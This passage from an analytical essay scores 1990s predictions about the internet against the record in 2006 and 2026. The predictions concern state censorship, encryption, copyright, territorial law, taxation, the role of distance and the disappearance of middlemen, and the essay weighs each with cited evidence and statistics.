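Individual cases are better evidence for claim 2. In January 2026, during mass protests, Iran shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days. In February, after the United States and Israel attacked, it imposed a second shutdown, which kept most of the population offline for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown in the survey's history. Vesteinsson reports that by May, Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which gave access to the global network at five times the normal price to subscribers who accepted surveillance.

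Barlow had expected satellites to end this kind of isolation by bringing the internet to anyone with a small dish in the attic. The satellites arrived, but Iran jammed their signals and made owning a terminal riskier. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns of satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before.

Claim 2 fails for both 2006 and 2026 (0 for each). It requires most users in censoring countries to reach the sites their governments block. In 2026, most users in China don't, and China has far more internet users than any other censoring country. There is less evidence for 2006, but China already had over 100 million users then, and there is no sign that most of them got past its filters.

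A scorer could reasonably choose 0.5 by giving more weight to the eight years before Iran's 2026 shutdowns than to the scoring date. Iran fit the criterion during that period because it blocked Telegram in 2018 and Instagram in 2022, but tens of millions of Iranians kept using them for years. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025, yet 85% of under-16s in one early survey said they still used the platforms. Australia doesn't quite fit the criterion, because the sites stay open to everyone else and children only have to defeat or avoid an age check.

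### Claim 3: States cannot keep strong encryption from the public

Timothy May expected states to resist encryption, citing national security and crime prevention, and to fail. Encryption is mathematics that anyone can publish, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Its strength depends partly on key length, because each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one after searching for about eight days with his institute's computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸, or roughly 300 trillion trillion, times as many possible values.

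The US government first tried to supply the encryption itself. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher from the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could use the cipher while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the telephones, and the administration abandoned the plan within a few years.

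Export controls on encryption lasted longer. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and after copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. By Barlow's account, the administration got the 33 members of an international export agreement to accept its restrictions in December 1998, but a federal court then ruled against the American ban, and the administration rescinded it in 2000.

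At that point few people encrypted their messages, because it took effort. Companies removed that effort by making encryption the default. Apple and Google began encrypting the contents of new phones by default in the mid-2010s, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and receiver hold the keys, for more than a billion users. May had expected people to adopt encryption in defiance of the authorities, but most received it through software updates.

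Governments have since pressured the companies and people at either end. Britain passed a law in 2000 under which a person who refuses to decrypt a file can go to prison. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it open a dead gunman's iPhone, but withdrew the request after paying someone else to open it. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers instead of complying. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. European Union governments argued for years over whether to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse, and in November 2025 agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning.

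Some of the newest measures target encrypted connections themselves. According to Vesteinsson, Russian authorities reportedly told internet providers in March 2026 to bar people who use VPNs, and that month Utah passed a law requiring pornographic websites to check whether visitors from the state were using one.

Claim 3 held in both 2006 and 2026 (1). By 2006, people in China and the West routinely shopped and banked online using encryption that had been a controlled munition ten years earlier. By 2026, billions of people also used it for messaging, including in countries whose police and ministers had campaigned against it.

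The claim earns a full mark because the criterion is about encryption in general, which the Chinese state has not kept from the public. It has, however, kept end-to-end encrypted messaging from most of the population. It blocks WhatsApp and Signal, and the operator of WeChat, the dominant Chinese service, can read users' messages and must answer to the state. If "strong encryption" meant only private messaging, the claim would earn 0.5, because it would be true in many countries but false for over a billion people.

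Many of May's allies expected far more to follow. In the anthology *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, Ludlow explained "crypto anarchy" as carving out a space for activities beyond the reach of nation-states. In a 1993 statement that Elon University has preserved, Barlow imagined that with encrypted money, paying taxes "might become more or less voluntary". Encryption can hide a message's contents, but it doesn't stop a tax office from asking an employer what it paid its workers.

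### Claim 4: Copyright becomes unenforceable

Barlow argued in *The Economy of Ideas*, which Wired published in March 1994, that copyright had always protected the physical objects that carry ideas, not the ideas themselves. He said the law worked because books were hard to make and counterfeit sales were easy to spot. Once a work existed only as digital code, he argued, anyone could copy it at no cost and without the owner's knowledge, leaving no physical object for the law to protect.

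His second argument was that the law has to give way when it diverges too far from custom. When he asked audiences at his talks who had no unauthorised software on their computers, he never saw more than a tenth of the hands go up. Unusually for a writer of the period, he set a deadline, expecting the existing system to be "a smoking heap sometime in the next decade", or by about 2004.

For a while Barlow looked right. Napster, which began in 1999, kept an index of the music on its users' computers so that they could copy files from one another. In 2000 Barlow predicted that the record industry would crush Napster by legal force, and that systems with no central server, such as Gnutella, would take its place. Both predictions came true. Napster held none of the music, but its index was a control point, and court orders led it to shut down in 2001. The industry had no single company to sue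 over Napster's successors, so between 2003 and 2008 American record companies took legal action against about 35,000 individuals. This did little to stop unlicensed copying. IFPI, the industry's international trade body, estimated that 95% of music downloads in 2008 were unlicensed.

Revenue followed the same course. According to IFPI, worldwide recorded music sales fell from well over $20 billion in 1999 to around $14 billion in 2014. Piracy contributed to the decline, but so did listeners' new ability to buy one song instead of a whole album. Subscriptions to streaming services such as Spotify then reversed the decline, and revenue reached $29.6 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is still about a third below the 1999 level.

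Piracy continues on a large scale. MUSO, a company that tracks it, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites in 2024, mostly for television and publications rather than music. In a 2023 IFPI survey, a minority of respondents (29%) said they sometimes got music from unlicensed sources. But copyright owners can do a good deal to limit access to pirated copies. Google has received requests to remove more than ten billion links from its search results, and YouTube automatically checks uploads against files that owners supply. Pirates repost copies elsewhere, but removal still keeps many copies away from people who aren't looking very hard. Roberts's account of friction fits copyright about as well as it fits politics.

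Claim 4 scores 0.5 for 2006, when most music downloads were unlicensed but copyright owners could still get websites and companies to remove copies. It scores 0 for 2026 because neither part of the criterion is true.

Another part of Barlow's 1994 essay holds up better. He predicted that trade in information would depend "more on relationship than possession", and that paying for it would be like buying a ticket to a continuous show. That describes a streaming subscription well, and he wrote it more than a decade before Spotify existed. He also thought that people avoided paying for software less from dishonesty than because paying was inconvenient, and music companies recovered only after they made paying easy. His defenders can argue that he deserves half a mark because the old system did collapse, since the industry stopped depending on the sale of copies. But he expected the new business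 to grow because copyright had failed, and Spotify pays record companies because it can't legally stream their recordings without a licence.

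## Scoring the claim that borders would stop mattering

According to claims 5 to 8, governments would be unable to tax what their citizens bought from foreign websites or make those websites treat their citizens differently, largely because nobody online would know where anyone else was. Either power goes beyond filtering, which lets a government keep its citizens away from a foreign website.

### Claim 5: States cannot apply territorial law, because users' location is unknowable

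In 2000 anyone in France could open Yahoo's American auction site and browse Nazi uniforms, medals and photographs. Greenberg (2002), in *A Return to Lilliput*, put the number at about 1,500 that September. Displaying them for sale was a crime in France. LICRA, a French group that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, wrote to Yahoo on 5 April and gave it eight days to act, then sued in Paris. Yahoo did not dispute that the sales broke French law, but argued that the site was meant for Americans, that the First Amendment protected the listings, and that it had no technical way to keep French visitors out.

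On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France. When Yahoo told him in July that nobody could do this, he appointed a panel of three experts to check. They were the French consultant François Wallon, Ben Laurie from Britain, and Vinton Cerf, an American who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) explains the panel's reasoning. An internet provider can give its customers only the network addresses it has received, so a website can usually identify a visitor's provider from the address, and the country from the provider. The French providers' association told the panel that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that did not look French, so about 79% did. A survey had found that these members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying 79% by 87%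 gives 69%, and the panel estimated that a website could identify about 70% of French users. The E-Commerce Times report of the hearing gives a range of 70 to 80%, which apparently combines this estimate with the 79% for the association's members alone.

Most of the misses had ordinary causes. For example, AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia because AOL used an American company's network. Laurie and Wallon proposed asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. Cerf objected that people could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, but according to the judge, he accepted the 70% figure at the hearing.

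Yahoo's advertising also undermined its plea, because its American auction site already showed French-language banners to visitors from France. Yahoo called the technology behind them crude. Gomez replied that if so, Yahoo was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, and he believed neither. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

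In early January 2001 Yahoo announced a ban on Nazi memorabilia in its auctions. The BBC's *Yahoo! bans Nazi sales* (2001) quoted a spokesman denying that a French court's ruling was the reason, but a case summary by UNODC, the United Nations crime office, treats the change as a result of the court's order. The timing favours the UN's reading. Yahoo had property in France, as Gannon points out in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, so it couldn't simply ignore a French court.

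Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable, and won in 2001 on First Amendment grounds. It told CNET, in *Court shields Yahoo from French laws*, that it would keep its ban anyway. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in January 2006 by six votes to five. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) records that eight of the eleven judges thought the court had jurisdiction over the French groups, but three of those eight thought the dispute was not ready for a decision and joined the three who found no jurisdiction in voting to dismiss. The majority thought it "extremely unlikely" that Yahoo's American business would ever pay a penalty, according to EDRi (2006), a European digital rights association. In France, Yahoo's former chief executive faced criminal charges over the auctions, but JURIST (2005) reported that an appeals court had upheld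 his acquittal.

Johnson and Post had written that there was "no necessary connection between an Internet address and a physical jurisdiction". The Paris experts agreed, and noted that even yahoo.fr did not correspond to an address on a French network. But the court only needed a connection that held most of the time, and one already existed because people usually buy internet access from a provider in their own country.

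Websites now use visitors' locations constantly, for example to show films only where they have a licence. MaxMind, which sells one of the main location databases, advertises country-level accuracy above 99%. About half of American states now require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and Pornhub's owner has responded by blocking visitors from many of those states. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that after such laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%. Making foreign companies act on a visitor's location was harder than detecting it.

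Claim 5 scores 0 for both 2006 and 2026. The best argument for partial credit comes from another part of the 1996 article, where Johnson and Post warned that if Minnesota could regulate any site its residents could open, so could Singapore and Iraq. In *Cyberlaw 2.0*, Geist described the result as a borderless internet that becomes bordered while "bordered laws become borderless". The European Union's data protection law, for instance, binds companies anywhere that offer services to people in Europe. Yahoo's ban also applied to Americans, who could legally buy what it removed. Post (2002) still maintained that traditional legal tools could not resolve such conflicts, and he may be right. But these conflicts arise because too many governments apply their law, whereas claim 5 predicted that none would be able to.

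### Claim 6: States lose tax and financial regulation

Johnson and Post wrote that regulators of banks and securities "seem likely to lose their battle" to apply local rules to a global market, because so much traffic crossed borders. They expected agencies that claimed power over foreign sites to do no better. One example was New Jersey's securities regulator, which had asserted the right to shut down any offending web page that people in the state could open. They also extended the forecast to the licensing of banks, doctors and lawyers, because these rules assumed that a professional worked in a particular place.

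*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former Times editor William Rees-Mogg, made a bolder prediction about tax. They argued that states collect taxes by threatening people and seizing property, which works well on farms and factories that can't move. They compared taxpayers to cows kept in a field for milking, and added, "Soon, the cows will have wings." They predicted that once the most productive people earned their living online and kept their wealth in encrypted money, force would achieve little, and governments would have to compete for them as customers.

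If the claim that borders would stop mattering were right, tax revenue should have shrunk relative to the economy, especially in rich countries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that its members' tax revenue averaged roughly 33% of GDP in the mid-1990s and 34.1% in 2024, the highest on record. In the United States, home to most of the large internet companies, the ratio fell from about 27% to about 26%.

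Even if the rich had escaped taxation, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted, the ratio could have stayed stable because governments taxed everyone else more heavily. Company profits are probably the best place to look for such an escape, because they are much easier to move than workers. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24%, partly because governments competed with each other. But corporate taxes bring in a larger share of GDP than they did in the mid-1990s, because profits have grown.

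#### Online sales and online finance

Governments were slow to tax online sales. A 1992 Supreme Court decision barred American states from making sellers collect sales tax if they had no physical presence in the state. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but hardly any did. The court overturned this rule in 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and every state with a general sales tax now requires large remote sellers to collect it. The European Union has made foreign sellers charge value added tax on downloads since 2003. In 2021 it ended an exemption for cheap parcels and made online marketplaces responsible for the tax on many foreign sellers' goods. The main obstacles had been legal rules and the cost of collecting small sums, and governments could change both.

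Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was a good test of financial regulation because it said for years that it had no headquarters. It still had American customers, and in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder went to prison for four months. (President Trump pardoned him in 2025.)

Ordinary bank accounts have also become harder to hide. Since 2017, tax authorities in more than 100 countries and territories have automatically exchanged information about foreigners' accounts. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that this had cut offshore tax evasion by individuals to about a third of its earlier level in less than ten years. Davidson and Rees-Mogg had expected wealthy individuals like these to move beyond the reach of tax authorities.

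Software that nobody operates is a harder problem for regulators. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum network that mixes users' money so that outsiders can't trace it. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but in 2024 an appeals court ruled that programs nobody could own or change were not property the Treasury could block. The programs kept running throughout. Prosecutors pursued the people who wrote them, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one developer of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

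#### Whether tax avoidance rescues the claim

Multinational companies have done much of what *The Sovereign Individual* said individuals would be able to do. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. Digital companies can do this easily by assigning patents or software to a subsidiary in a country where they employ few people. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

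Corporate profit shifting is a large failure of taxation, but it has little to do with the reasons the predictors gave. Tax offices know where Apple and Google are. The companies shift profits through declared subsidiaries, using rules that governments wrote and that some defend because they gain from them. In 2024 the European Union's highest court made Apple pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, even though Ireland had opposed collecting them. Profit shifting doesn't meet the criterion, which concerns taxes on online sales and the enforcement of financial rules, because avoiding corporate tax affects neither. Someone who cares only about the outcome could still count it as partial support for the claim.

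Claim 6 therefore scores 0 for 2026. It gets 0.5 for 2006, when large economies left much cross-border online shopping untaxed but could already enforce financial rules online. In October 2006, for example, Congress ordered American banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites, most of which were abroad.

### Claim 7: Distance stops mattering

Economists can measure how much distance matters because trade between countries follows a regular pattern. Large economies trade more with each other than small ones do, and distant countries trade less than neighbours. The usual equation, called the gravity equation because it resembles Newton's law, is

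ln(trade) = a + b × ln(GDP of one country) + c × ln(GDP of the other) − d × ln(distance)

The distance coefficient, d, is the approximate percentage by which trade falls when distance rises by 1%. If d is 1, doubling the distance halves trade. The death of distance would mean that d had fallen to about 0, so that distance barely helped to predict trade.

*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2008) collected 1,467 estimates of the distance effect from 103 papers. The average was about 0.9, which means doubling the distance between two countries cuts their trade by 46%. The effect rose around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high afterwards, despite cheaper telephone calls, container ships and the early internet.

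Most of that trade is in physical goods, which cost more to ship over longer distances. Blum and Goldfarb (2006), in *Does the Internet Defy the Law of Gravity?*, avoided this problem by studying which foreign websites Americans visited around the beginning of 2000. Opening a page from Australia costs no more than opening one from Canada, so if distance mattered only because of transport costs, it should not have affected visits. For software and other products where taste matters little, they found no statistically detectable effect. For music, games and pornography, a 1% increase in distance reduced visits by 3.25%, a much steeper decline than in ordinary trade. They had controlled for language, income and immigration, so they attributed the effect to similar tastes among people who live near each other.

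Online shopping falls between these cases, because buyers search online but the goods still have to be shipped. *The Geography of Trade in Online Transactions* (Hortaçsu, Martínez-Jerez and Douglas, 2009) examined sales on eBay and MercadoLibre, its Latin American counterpart. Distance discouraged trade less than it did offline, but people bought unusually often from sellers in their own city. Some of the goods, such as opera tickets, were useful only locally. Buyers also seemed to value being able to confront a seller who cheated them.

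The best comparison of online and offline trade is *There Goes Gravity* (Lendle, Olarreaga, Schropp and Vézina, 2016), which compared eBay sales with ordinary trade for the same 61 countries and kinds of goods. It found that the effect of distance was 65% smaller on eBay. If the offline distance coefficient is 0.9, the online one would be about 0.3, so doubling the distance would cut sales by roughly 20% instead of 46%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to eBay making it easier for buyers to find distant sellers and judge whether to trust them. Its data are from the 2000s, and the effect of distance may have fallen since. When eBay introduced better machine translation for some markets in 2014, exports through the site to those markets rose by about 11% (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019).

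Distance also predicts who talks to whom. In *Social Connectedness*, Bailey and colleagues (2018) used Facebook's records to map friendships between American counties. On average, about 63% of a user's US friends lived within 100 miles. People can message someone on the other side of the world for free, but most send messages to those they met at school or at work.

Claim 7 fails its criterion, but it gets 0.5 for both years because a narrower reading of Cairncross is true. She argued that distance would stop determining the cost of communicating electronically. This was already largely true in 2006, when people could make free international calls over Skype, and by 2026 billions of people took it for granted. Hapgood's statement that the net would erode the relevance of geography was also true. A stricter scorer could give 0 because cheap calls were already easy to foresee in 1997 and readers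 took the title to mean much more.

### Claim 8: Online communities make their own law and states defer

Johnson and Post expected online law to develop as merchant law had in the Middle Ages. Local lords' law was mainly about land, and they did not understand the disputes of traders who crossed borders, so the traders developed their own rules and the lords left them alone. Online, the people who ran each system could enforce its rules by banishing anyone who broke them. Users who disliked the rules could move to another system far more easily than a French citizen could move to Armenia to live under Armenian law. Johnson and Post thought this made online rules more legitimate than many national laws.

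Their main example was the domain name system, which matches names such as yahoo.com to network addresses. Companies were already fighting over names that resembled their trademarks. Johnson and Post wanted an authority based on the network itself to register names and settle these disputes. They hoped that if this authority behaved responsibly, the US government, which had paid for the system's early development, would not bother to take control.

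The US government did intervene to keep control of the internet's domain name system. Gannon recounts how Jon Postel, the engineer who had long administered the system, told the operators of almost all its central servers to take instructions from his computer. He backed down after senior White House officials threatened him with serious legal consequences. In 1998 the government handed administration of the system to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation in California, under a contract with the Department of Commerce.

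In 1999 ICANN introduced a procedure much like the one Johnson and Post had wanted. Anyone who registers a .com name agrees to it. To win a case, a trademark owner has to prove that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A private panel decides from written submissions, usually within about two months, and can cancel the name or transfer it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that designed the procedure at the US government's request, now handles more than 6,000 of these cases a year.

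Courts don't treat the procedure's results as final, however. A holder who loses has ten business days to sue before the transfer takes effect. In 2001 an American appeals court ruled in *Sallen v. Corinthians* that a federal court could overturn a panel's decision, and in 2003 another returned barcelona.com to a holder who had lost it to the city of Barcelona. Few losers sue because lawsuits are expensive, so in practice the panel's decision usually stands.

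The United States voluntarily gave up one power in October 2016, when it let its contract with ICANN expire. No government now supervises the central list of names. This is probably the clearest case of a state deferring to an internet institution. But ICANN is still a Californian corporation. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged it to block the sale of the .org registry to a private investment firm, and ICANN blocked the sale two weeks later.

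Large platforms settle far more disputes than ICANN's panels do. eBay's managers said it was resolving about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers by the early 2010s, most of them through software alone. Social networks remove posts and close accounts on a similar scale. American law leaves most of these decisions to the platforms, partly because of a section of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, the same law that had enraged Barlow. European law increasingly regulates them. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court held that Facebook could not enforce its hate speech rules against users without informing them and hearing their side. EU law now requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, and lets users take their complaints to outside bodies or to court.

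#### Johnson and Post's reassessment in 2006

Johnson and Post reassessed their article ten years later. First Monday's *Volume 11, Number 2* (2006) reprinted it with a new essay in which they applied its argument to virtual worlds, meaning online games and similar spaces where thousands of people act through characters. The essay grew out of an October 2005 debate, which the law professor Michael Froomkin judged and recorded in *My notes from the ‘The Great Debate’ at State of Play III* (2005).

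According to Froomkin, Post thought it almost self-evident that territorial law was wrong for virtual worlds. He argued that rules are not really law unless people can know in advance which ones apply to them. Joel Reidenberg, another law professor, replied that the users, their equipment and their money were all in physical places where states had interests to protect. Tim Wu offered eBay as evidence. The company had wanted to settle disputes entirely online, and this worked for a large share of cases, but it needed ordinary law, backed by force, to deal with thieves who didn't care about their standing on the site.

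In 2006, Johnson and Post defended a narrower version of their 1996 thesis. Duranske's *Revisiting David Post and David Johnson’s 2006 Article on Virtual Worlds* (2008) quotes them as writing that it "will help clarify the profound jurisdictional muddle" to think of online communities as potentially separate places with their own law. The alternative, they wrote, was to tell users to obey some 140 sovereigns at once. The 1996 article had covered the whole network, but their later examples came mainly from games, and they presented separateness as a useful way of thinking. They also asked how often users would go to court over the small sums involved.

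Even games were poorly separated from the rest of the world. In *Virtual Borders*, Grimmelmann observed that many designers wanted governments to stay out of their worlds but also wanted courts to stop players from selling magic swords for dollars. The first demand assumes that a virtual world is a separate place, and the second that what happens outside it affects what happens inside. Duranske, a litigator, expected judges to be unimpressed by claims that a virtual world was independent if its users could cash out. But he agreed with Johnson and Post that most disputes were too small for a lawsuit and that companies would settle them through their own procedures.

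Claim 8 scores 0.5 for both 2006 and 2026. Private rules probably settle most online disputes, but courts can and do overrule them. Someone who thinks a community's rules have to come from its members could defend a 0, because companies write nearly all the rules that matter. But Johnson and Post counted the terms of service of CompuServe and America Online as online law, so company rules fit their forecast. They considered such rules legitimate because users could leave, but leaving is much harder when a person's friends or customers are all on one platform.

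## Scoring the claim that middlemen would disappear

The platforms that write most of the rules online are intermediaries, which many forecasters in the 1990s expected to disappear. Claims 9 to 12 apply this prediction to shopping, publishing, paying for creative work, and the network itself.

### Claim 9: Middlemen in commerce disappear

Transaction costs are the time and money a buyer spends finding sellers, comparing them, agreeing on terms and making sure the goods arrive. Singh explains in *Intermediaries in E-Commerce* that middlemen make money by reducing these costs. Forecasters therefore reasoned that if the internet reduced them for everyone, middlemen would have less to offer.

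Benjamin and Wigand (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, illustrated the argument with the price of a shirt, which was $52.72 when sold through a wholesaler and a retailer, and $41.34 without the wholesaler. A manufacturer selling directly to the buyer over the network could charge $20.45, 61% less than the original $52.72. Benjamin and Wigand thought this might threaten every intermediary between manufacturer and consumer, probably within about ten years.

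In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates described a "friction-free capitalism" in which a shopper's computer would find the best price or haggle with sellers' computers, often with nobody else involved. The network itself would be "the universal middleman", according to a passage in Elon University's archive. But Gates expected many years to pass before there were significantly fewer middlemen.

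Benjamin and Wigand considered who would own the universal middleman, which Gates did not address in that passage. They noted that airline reservation systems had cut the airlines' profits while the systems' own profits stayed high. They called this the "market-maker effect": buyers do well, producers lose their margins, and whoever runs the marketplace keeps the rest. The broker Charles Schwab was already collecting half of the 0.5% annual fee charged by a typical mutual fund in its marketplace, or $25 million a year on $10 billion of investments. Benjamin and Wigand also worried that the owner of the "market choice box", the device and software through which a household would see what was for sale, could favour some sellers and shut out others. Apple's App Store, which opened 13 years later, fits that description well.

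#### The case for new intermediaries

*Intermediaries and Cybermediaries* (Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield, 1995) replied that electronic markets could as plausibly have more intermediaries as fewer. It accepted that the network would make it cheaper for producers to deal directly with customers, but pointed out that it would also make it cheaper for producers and customers to deal with a shop.

Suppose selling a shirt directly costs the manufacturer $12, with $4 for coordination and $8 for work such as displaying, packing and delivering it. Selling through a shop costs $11, because coordination costs $5 but the shop, which handles thousands of products, does the other work for $6. If the network halves coordination costs only for direct sales, selling directly costs $10 and the manufacturer drops the shop. But if it halves them for both, selling through the shop costs $8.50, and the shop's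 advantage grows from $1 to $1.50.

Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield later turned this argument into testable propositions in *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace* (1998). They expected goods to pass through fewer hands on their way to the buyer, but more organisations to take part in each sale, with specialists handling search, reviews or payment. They also expected producers to hesitate to bypass powerful intermediaries. Air France, for example, had considered giving large corporate customers their own ticket printers, but dropped the idea because it feared retaliation from travel agents, who still sold far more seats than its electronic system did.

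Early evidence favoured the reply. *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries* (Bailey and Bakos, 1997) found intermediaries taking on new roles in thirteen case studies, though that is too few to show how common this was. *Explaining Cybermediation* (Jin and Robey, 1999) already called the early forecasts shortsighted.

#### Four trades

The prediction was most accurate for travel agents. American travel agencies employed 179,600 people in 1995, 191,600 at their peak in 1997 and 93,800 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, an annual count of jobs by industry. That count includes people who work for online agencies, so the number of agents is a better measure. The *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put it at 124,030, and the Bureau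 of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* put it at 61,500 in 2025. The true decline was a little steeper, because only the 2025 figure includes the self-employed.

Other causes contributed to the loss of travel agent jobs. Airlines had stopped paying agents standard commissions by 2002. Agencies' output fell by 13.1% in 2001, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that the September attacks sharply reduced air travel that year. But jobs did not return to their earlier level when travel recovered, and the internet is the most likely reason. The trade has since stopped shrinking, except during the pandemic, and official forecasters expect almost no change in the number of agents by 2035.

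Much of the agents' business went to new intermediaries. In 2024, customers booked $166 billion of travel through Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com. The company's revenue was $23.7 billion, or about 14% of that amount.

The number of stockbrokers grew. In 1996 the SEC, the American securities regulator, supervised more than 530,600 registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities, at about 8,500 firms. *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* (Sokobin, 2026) reports 639,723 at 3,184 firms for 2025. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and the American population grew faster than the number of representatives, but the trade didn't disappear. More than half of the representatives are now also registered as investment advisers, so many of them sell advice as well as trades.

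The price of a trade fell sharply. Charles Schwab's online commission was $39 in 1996, $14.95 in 2000 and nothing from 2019, according to the company's *Celebrating 50 Years of Innovation* (2023). The decline began before the internet. The SEC abolished fixed commissions in 1975, and Schwab then offered trades for $70 (Fortune, 2019). Brokers also found other ways to charge. Schwab, for instance, offers automated investment advice without an advisory fee, partly because its bank earns money on the cash that customers have to hold.

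Estate agents did even better. The Department of Justice's *NAR Membership 1908-2005* shows that the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body, had 719,673 members in 1995. By June 2026 it had 1,439,163, according to GAAR's *Even in a Tougher Market, REALTORS® Are Holding Their Ground* (2026). Some members do very little business, so the share of sellers who don't use an agent is a better test. Florida Realtors' *FSBOs Reach All-Time Low* (2025) reports that this share fell from as much as 21% in 1985 to 5% in 2025. These figures come from the agents' own association, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents would disappear.

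Buyers can now see most listings for free, but few bargain with agents over fees. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that 66% of housing counsellors said their clients negotiated agents' fees only sometimes, rarely or never. Most people buy few homes and could lose a lot from a mistake.

The number of American bookshops fell by about half, from 12,151 in 1998 to 6,045 in 2019, according to the Census Bureau. But most of their customers did not start buying directly from authors or publishers. By most estimates Amazon sells more than half of the printed books bought in the United States, which makes it a larger intermediary than any bookshop chain was.

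#### What the new intermediaries charge

Amazon handles about 40% of American online retail sales. Most of the items it sells belong to other companies, which pay it commission and often fees for storage, delivery and advertising. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that these charges took close to half of many sellers' revenue. In China, the world's largest online market, three companies (Alibaba, JD.com and the owner of Pinduoduo) account for most online shopping.

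Apple and Google long charged 30% on most digital purchases made in apps, but cut this to 15% for small developers in 2021. Courts and regulators have since made both companies allow other ways to pay in some countries. Sellers with their own websites avoid these commissions, but many pay Google for advertisements so customers can find them. Google earned $198 billion from search and related advertising in 2024.

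Benjamin and Wigand's shirt example shows how the shares have changed. American clothing prices are about the same as in 1995, so the example uses the same price for both years. In 2026 the manufacturer sells the shirt on Amazon, which charges 17% commission on clothing that costs more than $20. The table assumes $5.50 for storage, packing and delivery, and 10% of the price for advertising on Amazon.

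| Who receives the money | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $20.45 (39%) | $32.99 (63%) |
| Wholesaler and retailer | $32.27 (61%) | – |
| Amazon, commission | – | $8.96 (17%) |
| Amazon, storage and delivery | – | $5.50 (10%) |
| Amazon, advertising | – | $5.27 (10%) |
| **Price paid** | **$52.72** | **$52.72** |

In this example the intermediaries' share falls from 61% to 37%, so the forecasters were right that the network could reduce it. But the manufacturer now has to pay for returns and unsold stock, which the shop used to handle. If Amazon took half, as the Federal Trade Commission alleged it did from many sellers, the manufacturer would keep about $26. A single company also collects the intermediaries' entire share, and it can raise its fees or move the shirt down the search results.

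Claim 9 scores 0 for both 2006 and 2026, because most online spending passed through a retailer or marketplace in both years. The best case for half a mark is travel, where airlines and hotels sell a lot through their own websites. Gates's 1995 book predicted that there would eventually be significantly fewer middlemen. The Independent quotes him as later saying that he had used "friction-free capitalism" to describe a market where buyers and sellers could find each other quickly and cheaply. Buyers and sellers can now do that, but this defence doesn't cover his prediction about middlemen.

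### Claim 10: Anyone can publish without a gatekeeper's consent

Publishers and broadcasters used to decide both whether a work appeared and whether anyone noticed it. The forecasters were mostly thinking of the first decision. Book and Frontani recount that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted people to be as free to publish on it as to read it. Vice President Al Gore went further in December 1993 and, unusually, gave a timeframe. He predicted that in ten to fifteen years, anyone who wanted to start a business delivering information would "have the means of reaching customers".

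Permission to publish is now easy to get, and few people who upload videos or self-publish books have to persuade an editor first. YouTube says people upload more than 20 million videos a day. Authors in the United States self-published about 2.6 million books in 2023, counting only those with an ISBN.

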